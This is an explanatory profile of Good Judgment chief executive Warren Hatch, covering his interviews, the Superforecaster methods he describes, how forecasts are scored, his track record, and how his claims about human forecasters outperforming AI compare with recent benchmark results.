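# Warren Hatch's interviews and talks on forecasting and AI

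## Who is Warren Hatch, and where has he spoken?

Warren Hatch is the chief executive of Good Judgment Inc, a New York company that sells probability forecasts of political, economic and other events. The company grew out of research by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who studied which people forecast world events accurately, and why. It calls its most accurate forecasters Superforecasters, a term it has trademarked, and Hatch is one of them. Since 2020 he has explained the company's methods in podcasts, talks and press interviews, and journalists have also asked him whether AI systems can forecast just as well.

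Hatch has a history degree from the University of Utah, a master's in Russian and international policy studies from the Middlebury Institute and a doctorate in politics from Oxford, according to the hosts of Manifold, a podcast that interviewed him in 2020. He managed portfolios at Morgan Stanley and later became a partner at Catalpa Capital, a smaller investment firm. Around 2011, while still on Wall Street, he read Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which made a lasting impression on him, according to Popular Science's *Can people be trained to forecast the future*. He then volunteered as a forecaster for Tetlock and Mellers's team in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. He rose to Superforecaster, though Good Judgment says in a note on one of his interviews that he "wasn't an instant success". He was president of Good Judgment by June 2018, according to *Warren Hatch*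 (2018), an author's note from the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor. He became chief executive on 1 October 2019, according to a press release that the blog Eponymous Pickle (2019) reposted.

### The tournament and the company

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran the tournament. The US government set up the agency in 2006 to find better methods of intelligence work. Jason Feifer, who interviewed Hatch for the March 2022 Build for Tomorrow podcast episode *Real Ways to Predict the Future*, traces IARPA's origin to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the failure to anticipate them. In 2011 IARPA opened a forecasting competition to the public under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five teams entered, and thousands of ordinary people put probabilities on world events. Questions in such contests have a deadline and a stated test for "yes".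 Once a question resolves, meaning the outcome is no longer in doubt, the organisers can score every forecast against what happened.

Two years later, the only team left was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Feifer, the other four teams had not been accurate enough. Tetlock and Mellers had recruited 3,200 volunteers, and about 2% of them, or some 64 people, showed real skill and were named Superforecasters.

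The title rewards accuracy, and someone can know a subject well without forecasting it accurately. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes a former US diplomat named Marc who had worked on China for years and probably knew more about it than anyone else on the platform. He did badly on the China questions but much better on those about Africa, which he had never worked on, and he still finished in the top 2%.

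Feifer, the host, also told listeners that the team was 50% more accurate than IARPA's control group and, in some cases, better than government analysts with access to classified information. These are his claims, not Hatch's, and he gave no figure for the second or number of cases. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) draws on the academic literature, Tetlock's books and an interview with a Superforecaster, and judges the project an important source of evidence on how to predict accurately. Whatever the exact margin, volunteers achieved it in a research project in the early 2010s, so later forecasts by the company's panel need to be scored separately.

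Penn Today's *Are You a Super-forecaster?* reports that Tetlock and Mellers founded Good Judgment Inc as a private company. The company sells forecasts by Superforecasters and trains other people to forecast. Its customers include businesses and government agencies, according to Luckbox (2020), a magazine for investors. Its list of services also includes custom forecasts and a monitoring tool called FutureFirst.

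In March 2025, Good Judgment delivered a custom report, *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two organisations that direct charitable money. The report forecasts how much the US government would spend in fiscal year 2026, compared with 2024, on global health, all foreign assistance, HIV (through the programme known as PEPFAR) and malaria. The company also offers training, and a reporter for *Entrepreneur*, whose article appears on Magzter, attended a two-day workshop that Hatch helped to lead. About a dozen people took part, including one from the Department of Defense. They forecast whether China would try to take Taiwan within five years and estimated the area of the Mediterranean in square kilometres. Participants who do well come a step closer to joining the company's own network.

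This business gives Hatch a stake in the debate about AI, because clients have less reason to pay for his panel if software can match it in minutes. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting research, writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of Superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He wrote this after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such comparisons. Hatch's views on the limits of AI are worth considering because he has firsthand experience of forecasting, but he also sells a competing service, so scored comparisons should count for more.

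### How forecasters keep score

The usual yardstick is the Brier score. Take the probability the forecaster gave, find the gap between it and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the gap. The average over all questions is the score, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability for question i, and oᵢ the outcome, 1 or 0.

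Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, more than five times as bad. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so they would beat the forecaster if the event didn't happen. That one result would be little evidence of who is more skilled, because events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. Only a long run of questions can separate skill from luck.

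Squaring the error rewards forecasters for saying what they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who believes 70% but says 90% can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50%.

(Two versions of the score are in circulation. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* uses the older one, which adds the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes" and so doubles every number. On that scale a constant 50% scores 0.5. A reader who compares scores from different places should check the scale first.)

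A good Brier score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Resolution is the ability to move towards 0% or 100% when that is justified. If 60 of 200 questions end in "yes", a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell one question from another, and she scores 0.21. Suppose a colleague says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 happen, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he gets a better score of 0.09, entirely because of his higher resolution.

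The first forecaster in effect repeated the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Forecasters also call this the outside view because it treats a case as one of a class. It is a good starting point but a poor final forecast. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, argues that intelligence analysts often give base rates too little weight, but also that they may know things about a case that justify moving away from the average. His rule starts at the base rate and moves toward the analyst's own probability. The size of the move depends on the analyst's confidence, which rests on the evidence, on expertise and on how predictable the subject is.

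### Interviews, talks and press quotations

Hatch discusses his general views on forecasting at some length in four interviews. The physicist Steve Hsu, co-host of *Manifold*, posted the earliest, *Warren Hatch on Seeing the Future in the Era of COVID-19*, on 11 June 2020. In his summary, Hsu (2020) mentions teams, prediction markets and the growing collaboration between people and computers. Aviva Investors (2020) published a written interview the next month, largely about teamwork. The other two are podcasts on how to forecast better, Economics Explored's *How to be a Superforecaster w/ Warren Hatch, CEO of Good Judgment* and 3 Takeaways' *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting* (2024). The Guardian (September 2025), The New York Times (February 2026) and The Washington Post (March 2026) have carried shorter remarks. The Post published his remarks eight months before Alexander's article,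 in which Alexander wrote that almost nobody a year earlier had expected AI forecasters to get so good.

In a fifth long interview, on *Build for Tomorrow*, Hatch advises people who have a decision to make but no forecasting team. The directory Podm8 dates the episode to 31 March 2022. Hatch said Superforecasters have in common, first, pattern recognition and an open mind. He added that they are what he calls cognitively reflective, meaning that they pause over a new problem to ask whether the most obvious answer is right. He said about a third of them have at least one PhD.

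He then tested Feifer for overconfidence by asking him to estimate the year of Gandhi's birth with two numbers, an early year to mark 10% confidence and a late year to mark 90%. Feifer offered 1940 to 1955, but Gandhi was born in 1869. A player does this for ten questions, and by Hatch's rule the ranges should contain the right answer for nine of them. Strictly, it should be eight, since a range from the 10% point to the 90% point leaves out a tenth at each end. Nine in ten would need the 5% and 95% points.

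Hatch objected to how narrow Feifer's range was, not to his ignorance. Feifer had given a 15-year range even though he said he knew nothing about Gandhi. He decided afterwards that he should have said 1600 to 1980. Hatch thinks such errors matter because they compound. A person makes one decision on a false certainty, bases the next on the first, and ends up "really far out on a statistical limb". Feifer has since tried the quiz on dozens of people and says that almost all of them choose a range of 15 to 20 years. He doesn't mention keeping a count, so this is anecdotal, though believable. The quiz also tests only calibration, so a player could pass it with eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones.

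For personal decisions, Hatch recommends writing a list of pros and cons, putting it away for a week, and then writing a second one without looking at the first. Comparing the two shows which items appear in both and which have moved from one column to the other. He then suggests a "pre-mortem", which means imagining that you regret the decision six months from now and asking what went wrong. This can reveal hidden assumptions. He also advises talking the decision over with people who think differently, because members of a team too often share the same point of view. The advice is sensible, but the tournament doesn't support it in the way it supports his company's forecasts, because the tournament scored probabilities for public events with clear outcomes, while a person who changes jobs never finds out how staying would have gone.

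Techdirt, a technology site whose editor was another guest on the episode, reran it in full on 5 April as Techdirt's *Predicting The Future* (2022). Problem Solvers (2022), from *Entrepreneur*, seems to have rerun it too, on 5 September, since its programme note matches Feifer's opening words. Neither counts as a new interview. Hatch discussed choosing between many options in an earlier edition, Problem Solvers (2021), but only the programme note survives.

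The same is true of most of his other talks and broadcasts, and a producer's or organiser's note is not evidence of what Hatch said. In *The superforecasters* (2020), an 18-minute edition of BBC World Service's *Business Daily*, Manuela Saragosa spoke to Hatch about forecasting techniques and to Andreas Katsouris of PredictIt, a political prediction market. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. For *Effective Future Forecasting in a World of Uncertainty*, an undated World Governments Summit talk, the organisers announced that Hatch would discuss the mindset a forecaster needs to deal with noise. They also asked in their brief whether governments can rely on predictive tools.

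In December 2025 Hatch addressed the Global Humanitarian Policy Forum, held by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA) and the UN Foundation. The record of his talk is a single line under the title of Good Judgment's *Keynote Address at UN OCHA*. UN Web TV's *(Part 2) 2025 Global Humanitarian Policy Forum* (2025) describes the background to the forum, a funding crisis that had forced aid agencies to choose whom to help, but its summary does not name Hatch.

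Four interviews, including the *Economics Explored* episode, are undated. Luckbox's *A Superforecaster Looks Ahead* opens with Hatch's career and offers tips on making better predictions. It probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024, since a neighbouring article, Luckbox's *Where Are We Headed?*, looks ahead to the economy of 2024. In The New Abnormal's *Superforecasting*, the futurist Sean Pillot de Chenecey interviewed Hatch about putting numbers on subjective risks. Hatch talked to Michael Molnar about his start as a forecaster and the company's work for clients.

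| Date | Outlet | Format | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | BBC World Service | Radio interview | Forecasting techniques | Programme note |
| 11 June 2020 | Manifold, episode 50 | Podcast | Teams, markets, the pandemic | Transcript |
| July 2020 | Aviva Investors | Written interview | Superforecasters and teamwork | His answers |
| 6 September 2021 | Problem Solvers | Podcast | Choosing between options | Programme note |
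| 31 March 2022 | Build for Tomorrow | Podcast | Overconfidence and personal decisions | Transcript |
| Undated | World Governments Summit | Talk | Forecasting for governments | Title and organisers' brief |
| Undated | Economics Explored, episode 176 | Podcast | Becoming a Superforecaster | Episode notes |
| About the turn of 2023–24 | Luckbox | Magazine interview | The outlook, and forecasting tips | Introduction |
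| 31 December 2024 | 3 Takeaways, episode 230 | Podcast | Forecasting as a skill | Automatic transcript |
| September 2025 | The Guardian | Press report | AI and human forecasters | Quotation |
| 11–12 December 2025 | Good Judgment, on the UN forum | Keynote | Not stated | One-line note |
| February 2026 | The New York Times | Press report | Prediction markets and economists | Quotation |
| March 2026 | The Washington Post | Press report | Forecasting | Quotation |
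| Undated, by March 2026 | The New Abnormal | Podcast | Putting numbers to risks | Programme note |
| Undated | Good Judgment, with Michael Molnar | Interview | His start as a forecaster | Company's note |

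## What does he say makes a forecast accurate, and how did his forecasts turn out?

Hatch has described much the same routine since 2020. On 3 Takeaways he summarized it in four steps that anyone can use: start with a base rate, write down your reasons, exchange them with other people, and update your forecast. A carefully worded question has to come before these steps, and a score comes after them.

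Hatch wants forecasters to use numbers throughout because words hide disagreement. His example is President Kennedy, who inherited a plan to invade Cuba and was told by his advisers that it had a fair chance of success. Hatch says Kennedy took this to mean better than even, while the analysts had something like 25% in mind. Vague words also let forecasters claim they were right whatever happens, as when they say there is "a distinct possibility" of an event. Forecasts expressed in words like "maybe" and "possibly" also can't be averaged.

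### From the question to the score

Hatch thinks getting the question right is half the work. Early in the IARPA tournament, government officials asked whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua, but they didn't define construction. It could have meant a working canal, big roads through the jungle or a golden shovel in the ground. Only the shovel went in, so a forecaster who understood the project perfectly could still get the answer wrong. Hatch thought the shovel counted. Good Judgment's chief question writer, who trained as a lawyer, now writes terms for how each question will resolve, something like a small contract. Hatch put the failure rate for 2024 at about 0%.

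Big questions need to be broken into smaller ones. Hatch told Manifold that management consultants are good at describing the scenarios a client might face but don't claim to know which one will happen. His company turns each scenario into propositions that forecasters can test. A military planner could also ask whether sending a carrier group to the South China Sea would make a given result more likely. That kind of question is harder to score because the planner sees only what happens after the choice that was made, not what the other choice would have led to.

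The forecaster then looks up the base rate. Hatch puts all the data he can find into a spreadsheet. People tend to cling to the first number they think of and adjust it in small steps, so he wants that number to be a good one. To forecast the next presidential election, he would first ask how such elections usually go, whereas most people start with the candidates.

Forecasters who write down their reasons can check later whether they were right for the right reasons. In 2016 Hatch knew investors who bought shares because they expected a Democrat to win the presidency and the market to rise as a result. The Republican won, the market rose anyway, and they looked brilliant. Their profits gave them no reason to suspect a mistake, but a scored election forecast would have shown that they were lucky.

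Next the forecasters share their reasons in a team. Hatch told Aviva Investors that members don't know who their teammates are, so nobody can defer to the most senior person. He compares a question to a mosaic for which each member holds different tiles. The members should therefore differ in background and in their ideas of how the world works. They read one another's comments and then revise their forecasts. As a rule of thumb, Hatch guesses that the first forecast takes 80% of the work, and that the other 20%, spent on reading and rethinking, can produce 80% of the accuracy.

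The team doesn't have to agree, because the group's forecast is the median. Suppose five members say 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 90%. The mean is 40%, and the other four may resent the fifth for raising it. The median is 30%, and it would stay there if she said 99%, so she can speak freely. The drawback is that her forecast also has little effect on the median when she is the only one who knows something. Hatch answers that her teammates will learn from this and pay more attention to her next time, which helps with later questions but does little for the current one.

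Finally, everyone gets a score, since Hatch thinks forecasters improve through frequent feedback. He would like commentators to keep score too. He complained on Manifold that in February 2020 the economist Nouriel Roubini predicted a global downturn because he expected oil prices to spike, and a month later cited their collapse in support of the same prediction. Hatch calls such forecasts noise, meaning information uncorrelated with the outcome.

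### Teams against markets

The Good Judgment Project had some forecasters work alone, some trade in a prediction market and some join teams. Hatch told Aviva Investors that those who worked alone did clearly worse than the rest, and that teams did best most of the time.

He attributes the result to incentives. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if the Republican wins is trading at 60 cents. A trader with private evidence that it is worth 80 cents wants to buy before anyone else finds out, so she keeps quiet and might even spread false information. She may also bet against her own view of the election if she thinks the price has temporarily overreacted. A team member, by contrast, gains by sharing what she finds, because her team is competing with other teams on accuracy and sharing saves her colleagues the search.

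Hatch concedes that markets do better than teams when a question is a week or a month from resolving, but says teams do better earlier. He claims good results only for horizons of up to one or two years. For longer horizons, the company experiments with breaking a subject, such as the energy transition, into clusters of smaller questions.

The research supports him on teamwork. In a summary that appears in OODA Loop's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, the tournament's researchers say that collaborative teams improved accuracy in controlled experiments. The case against prediction markets depends more on the market. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022) reviewed all the studies they could find. They agreed that pooled forecasts generally beat prediction markets, but only the markets of the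 time, which had little money and a narrow range of traders.

The quality of the traders may matter too. In the tournament's fourth year, Superforecasters had their own market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two managers at Good Judgment, say it was about as accurate on the same questions as the project's leading algorithm for combining forecasts. Markets have also grown since then. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that annualised trading volume rose from $300 million to between $40 billion and $50 billion. Results from the thin markets of the early 2010s therefore don't show how a team would do against today's.

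### Bold forecasts and clever averaging

Hatch told Manifold that about half of ordinary forecasters' estimates fall between 35% and 65%, while half of Superforecasters' estimates are below 15% or above 85%. He said Superforecasters stay calibrated at these extremes, and that on some questions they reached an accurate forecast, such as 90%, about 300 days before the rest of the crowd.

He named no study for the split, but it would matter because a calibrated forecaster who says p can expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p). That is at most about 0.13 for forecasts below 15% or above 85%, and at least about 0.23 for those between 35% and 65%. The comparison is fair only if both groups answered the same questions, since anyone can safely say 2% when the question is easy. The 300 days apply to some questions, not to the average question.

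Software then combines the individual forecasts. Hatch said this could add 10 to 20 percentage points to accuracy during the research project, though he didn't explain what the percentage measured. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) also list better algorithms as a way to improve forecasts of unique geopolitical events, along with better forecasters, psychological interventions and finer probability scales.

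The project's leading algorithm, All Surveys Logit, gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The push makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence, because each is cautious without the evidence the others have. One simple way is to square the odds, which turns a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9).

Hatch's colleagues Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have since qualified the claim, writing that algorithms have not generally made Superforecasters much more accurate. A likely reason is that Superforecasters already move their forecasts toward the extremes without an algorithm. So the gain of 10 to 20 points probably applies to the research project's mixed crowd, and clients shouldn't expect it from today's professional panel.

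### Did Superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

On Manifold, co-host Corey told listeners that Superforecasters had outperformed CIA staff by 30% without seeing any classified material. Hatch neither endorsed nor corrected the figure. It comes from a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, who compared the top forecasters with the average intelligence analyst and cited a participant in the project.

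People usually cite a study for it by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence community's own prediction market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that the project's forecasts came from ordinary forecasters as well as Superforecasters, and say that no direct comparison of Superforecasters with the analysts' market exists. It is also unclear whether Ignatius drew on this study, since fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared.

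The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The All Surveys Logit algorithm weighted and sharpened the project's forecasts, while the analysts traded in a market with apparently low volume. According to technicalities and colleagues, the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they used a market too, and a simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% may therefore be due to the algorithm, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored with it. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, added in a comment on the review that analysts tend to specialise while the questions ranged widely, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have had to guess the price of the rouble.

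Hatch replied to the review on 8 March 2022. He objected that most of the research it covered didn't include Superforecasters, and said the best results come from combining Superforecasters with experts. His objection is fair, but it also weakens the 30% claim, because Goldstein's study had no group made up only of Superforecasters.

### The pandemic, an election and a tariff

Hatch prefers to argue from particular events, above all the pandemic. The table lists forecasts that he or his hosts have cited.

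| Forecast | Source | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2016 US election | Hatch, on Manifold | About 70% | The Republican won | About 0.49 |
| COVID cases reach six digits by March 2020 | Hatch, on Manifold | Not stated | Worldwide cases passed 100,000 in early March | None possible |
| More than 200,000 Americans die of COVID | Show notes, Economics Explored | 99% | The count passed 200,000 in September 2020 | 0.0001 |
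| A vaccine arrives far sooner than experts expect | Hatch, on 3 Takeaways | Not stated | US regulators authorised one in December 2020 | None possible |
| The US imposes a blanket tariff | Hatch, on 3 Takeaways | About 10% | A 10% baseline tariff with exemptions, April 2025 | 0.81 or 0.01 |

The pandemic forecasts look good, but Hatch and his hosts described them after the event. Hatch said that Superforecasters foresaw the six-digit caseload in January 2020, when few people were thinking about the virus. He didn't say whether he meant worldwide or American cases, or which day in March. The day matters because the worldwide count was still below 90,000 on 1 March. The forecast of deaths came with a probability of 99% but was dated only to "early 2020". That probability would have been far more impressive in February than in May.

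Hatch told 3 Takeaways that most experts, misled by models built on past data, had expected the virus to be contained. He said his forecasters did much better at predicting how fast it would spread and when a vaccine would arrive. The wider evidence is less favorable to generalists. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In one unpublished extension, a crowd of forecasters beat a crowd of experts by only about 3%. Hatch's complaint about missing Superforecasters may also apply here.

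He raised the 2016 election himself, as an example of people wrongly treating one upset as proof of a bad forecast. In the same interview he praised some Superforecasters from the Washington area who drove through the Midwest and upstate New York that summer, saw yard signs for only one party and changed their forecasts. The story is a good example of noticing a small signal, but the group still favoured the loser. Forecasters are also less likely to retell stories of trips on which yard signs misled them.

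The tariff forecast is the most instructive because Hatch stated it in advance. In the episode of 31 December 2024, he said that some sort of tariff seemed certain under the incoming administration, but he gave a blanket tariff "maybe a 10% probability". He thought tariffs on particular goods and countries were the greater risk. In April 2025, the administration announced a 10% baseline tariff on imports from nearly every country, though it exempted some goods and treated Canada and Mexico separately.

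If that counts as a blanket tariff, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad. If the exemptions disqualify it, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01, which is excellent. A question about "a tariff of at least 10% on most countries" would have resolved as yes, and one about "a tariff on all goods from all countries" as no. Hatch's own words support the reading that gives him the better score, because he contrasted an "across the board" tariff with one that exempted some countries. An importer who heard 10% and planned for business as usual would still have been badly unprepared. The Nicaragua canal example has the same problem, and a written question of the kind his company sells would have settled beforehand what counted.

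### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

Hatch told Manifold that clients who compared his panel with other sources had found that it performed better, but he gave no figures. Interest-rate forecasts can be tested publicly because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announces its decisions on a fixed schedule, and futures prices imply a probability for each one.

In October 2025 Joel Suss, a data journalist at the Financial Times, wrote that Superforecasters had so far beaten the market on that year's Fed decisions, as they had in 2023 and 2024. The passage appears in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*. In an earlier article, Suss put them 30% ahead of futures on average in 2024–2025, according to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Suss's comparisons are better evidence than a company's account of its own record because he works for an independent newspaper.

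The company has run its own test against Polymarket, a large prediction market. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared forecasts for 25 meetings of four central banks, each with three possible outcomes: raise, hold or cut. Superforecasters had an average score of 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. Superforecasters also had the better score on 76% of days. The test covers 1,756 daily forecasts but only 25 results, because all the forecasts for one meeting depend on the same decision.

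Ratios can also make a small lead look large. Cooper (2025) reported in *Fed Review-Oct 2025* that the Fed cut rates by a quarter of a point on 29 October 2025, and that its chair, Jerome Powell, warned that another cut in December was far from certain. By the week of the December meeting, Superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 99%. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) reported that a December cut would make the company about twice as accurate for the year as both futures and Polymarket, and the Fed did cut.

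Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the panel held at 100% on the September cut while the market stood in the low 90s. At 92%, the market's Brier score would be 0.0064, against zero for the panel. If the Fed had held rates, the panel would have scored 1, the worst possible score, and the market 0.85. The company's example from 2023 is more persuasive. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures swung sharply towards an end to the Fed's rate rises. The Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

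Another prediction market, Kalshi, has also beaten the futures. The outcome it favoured on the day before each Fed meeting since 2022 was correct every time, according to Briefly, a digest of the Fortune article. That fits Hatch's view that markets do well close to the deadline. The test is lenient, since it counts a favourite at 51% as much as one at 99%, and Fortune attributes much of Kalshi's advantage to a single meeting in September 2024. Even so, Kalshi's record means that beating the futures doesn't by itself show that teams forecast better than prediction markets.

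Fed decisions are also an odd test of the panel's main strength. In a February 2026 interview with The New York Times, Hatch discussed why Superforecasters have an edge when data are sparse and conditions are changing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press & News*. For interest rates, forecasters have decades of data and a market price that anyone can look up.

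## What has he said about AI, from 2020 to 2026?

Questions about interest rates are close to the kind that Hatch now expects AI to answer well. Since 2020 he has divided the work in much the same way, giving data-rich questions to machines and matters of judgment to people. But he has changed his view of how much machines can do, and his reasons for thinking people will keep the rest.

### Six years of remarks

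The subject came up on Manifold in June 2020 because co-host Corey remembered Hatch describing research into combined human and machine forecasts a couple of years earlier. Hatch said the results had been inconclusive, as far as he knew, but concluded that the future for human forecasters "is not in doubt for these sorts of subjective events". Inconclusive research can't support that much confidence, since it leaves open whether people add anything. Moments later he said, more carefully, that he expected machines to take over more areas of decision-making but that they were "not there yet" on subjective ones.

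He saw room for machines at three levels. An individual forecaster can use a spreadsheet or a more elaborate tool, such as a Bayesian network, which maps how the probability of one event depends on others. An algorithm can then combine the team's forecasts. Finally, an organisation can feed the combined forecast into a larger system, alongside findings from big data and machine learning, and use all of it to make decisions. In this scheme people still supply the probabilities for wars and elections. Hatch didn't discuss machines that read and answer questions about such events on their own, as AI forecasters do now.

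In December 2024, Hatch told 3 Takeaways that Tetlock had recently compared many AI models with Superforecasters, and that the best models "still lag by 20%". He said people did better "at least for now", but didn't explain what the 20% measured.

In September 2025 he conceded to The Guardian that AI would "excel in certain categories of questions, like monthly inflation rates", but said that people kept an advantage where data are sparse and judgment matters more. Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, quotes the remark in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* and suspects that it is right. He admits that he may be biased, because *Superforecasting*, published in 2015, ended with almost the same expectation.

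Hatch made the boldest version of this claim in The New York Times on 11 February 2026, in an article that Longterm Wiki lists as *Kalshi and Polymarket Create New Competition for Professional Economists*. He said that when data are sparse and conditions are in flux, machines are "backward looking by definition". He added: "And that's where I think the space for humans will remain." The quotation also appears in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. This version drops the qualifier "for now" and treats the limit on machines as a matter of definition, so a better machine could not disprove it, as it could a claim about who is ahead today.

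Later that year, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch complained that excitement had far outpaced measurement and called for a proper competition.

### Are machines "backward looking by definition"?

Hatch gave his reasoning in pieces, some on 3 Takeaways and some to the Times. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI systems rely on models, and models come from data about the past.
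2. When data are sparse or conditions are changing, the past is a poor guide.
3. Skilled human forecasters aren't tied to one model, so they notice small changes sooner.
4. People will therefore go on forecasting better than machines in those conditions.

The argument's first premise is a problem because people learn from the past too. On 3 Takeaways, Hatch applied this premise to both experts and AI, and blamed the experts' slowness early in the pandemic on models that filtered out subtle changes. The fault he described, loyalty to a fixed model, can affect people as well as AI.

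Superforecasters also rely on the past. Hatch starts his own forecasts with a base rate, and on Manifold he compared forecasters' hunches to the kind of intuition that Gary Klein studies, in which people learn to recognise situations through long experience.

The phrase "by definition" fits a statistical model better than a current AI forecaster. A statistical model of house prices has a fixed list of inputs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the example of a news article about a nearby building that has slowly begun to tilt. A person can tell without further research that this will probably lower the property's value, but the article is hard to turn into something an equation can use. Drawing conclusions from such material is called judgmental forecasting, and systems built on language models now attempt it. A language model's training data end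 at some date, but the system can search for news before it answers and find the article about the building.

Hatch also groups plentiful data with stable conditions, but a question can have one without the other. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, there was plenty of data on interest rates, but conditions were in flux. There may also be a lot of knowledge relevant to a question with few direct precedents. For example, a language model has been trained on accounts of many coups, even if the country in question has never had one.

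A better defence of Hatch would drop "by definition" and focus on how machines use the news they find. A system can search for new facts, but it learned from old text how much weight to give them. If threats of war have usually come to nothing, it may discount the next one just when something has changed. People make the same mistake, but a varied team may include someone who doesn't. Hatch told Manifold that a group with the same schooling, jobs and ideas is "just getting one person cloned multiple times". Several AI models trained on much the same text could be closer to that than a good human team is. People also see things that nobody has written down, like the yard signs of 2016, though most of what a forecaster knows about a distant country probably comes from reading too.

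This version makes a testable claim about performance, and several results from 2026 count against it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system outranked Superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about novel, one-off events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his view from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that Metaculus Pros still led the ten best bots, but by too little to rule out chance.

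Hatch's strongest remaining argument concerns the questions that such contests leave out. Alexander thinks researchers still need to learn how AI's success declines on less traditional questions, such as the conditional question of how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Hatch's question about sending a carrier group to the South China Sea is also conditional. But nobody has shown that people are good at these questions either.

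### People and machines together

Hatch has been more consistent in his belief that people and machines should work together. On Manifold he said that the first "computers" were people with pencils and adding machines. Machines took over the sums and left people more time for judgment, which he called "a great trade". Four years later he told 3 Takeaways that language models could help people "get to a better number faster", and that this made him very optimistic about the future with AI.

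There is a mathematical case for combining the two, and it doesn't depend on machines being backward looking. Let H be the average Brier score of the human forecasts and A that of the AI forecasts, and let D be the average squared gap between the two probabilities. If someone simply averages the two forecasts on every question, the result is:

Score of the mix = (H + A)/2 − D/4

Suppose people forecast 60%, the AI forecasts 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. An equal mix of the two forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The AI alone did better on this question, but if the two are equally accurate over many questions and sometimes disagree, the mix will be more accurate than either.

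By the same formula, the mix beats the AI alone only while H − A is less than D/2. If the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04, so an equal mix helps as long as the human score is worse by less than 0.02. Giving the human forecast less weight would allow for a larger gap. Hatch's advice to use both is therefore safest when people and machines are about equally good, which makes it sounder in 2026 than in 2024, when by his account the machines were well behind. The advice gets weaker if AI pulls far ahead, and a client would still have to decide whether a small gain was worth paying for a human panel.

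People may also be useful for deciding which questions to ask. Gardner argues that good questions will become more valuable as answers become easier to get. Someone who asked on 1 September 2001 whether terrorists would soon attack the United States would have got a low probability that told them little, but asking would have drawn attention to the danger. Good Judgment similarly objects that ForecastBench doesn't test the work of formulating questions. But machines may learn to formulate questions too.

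### Where does he think AI is heading?

Hatch has said much less about what AI will become. In 2020 he suggested that radiology might be one field where machines would outperform people and take over. A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women has since tested AI in breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Hatch was right that AI would become good at this work. But the trial kept radiologists involved, so it supports his case for collaboration more than his suggestion that machines might take over.

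He has also named AI as a possible source of disaster. On 3 Takeaways he described "dark gray swans", unlikely events that would have a large impact but that an alert forecaster can at least see coming. He thought many AI developments could be among them, along with another pandemic, wildfires and a conflict in Korea. He didn't say which developments he meant or how likely they were.

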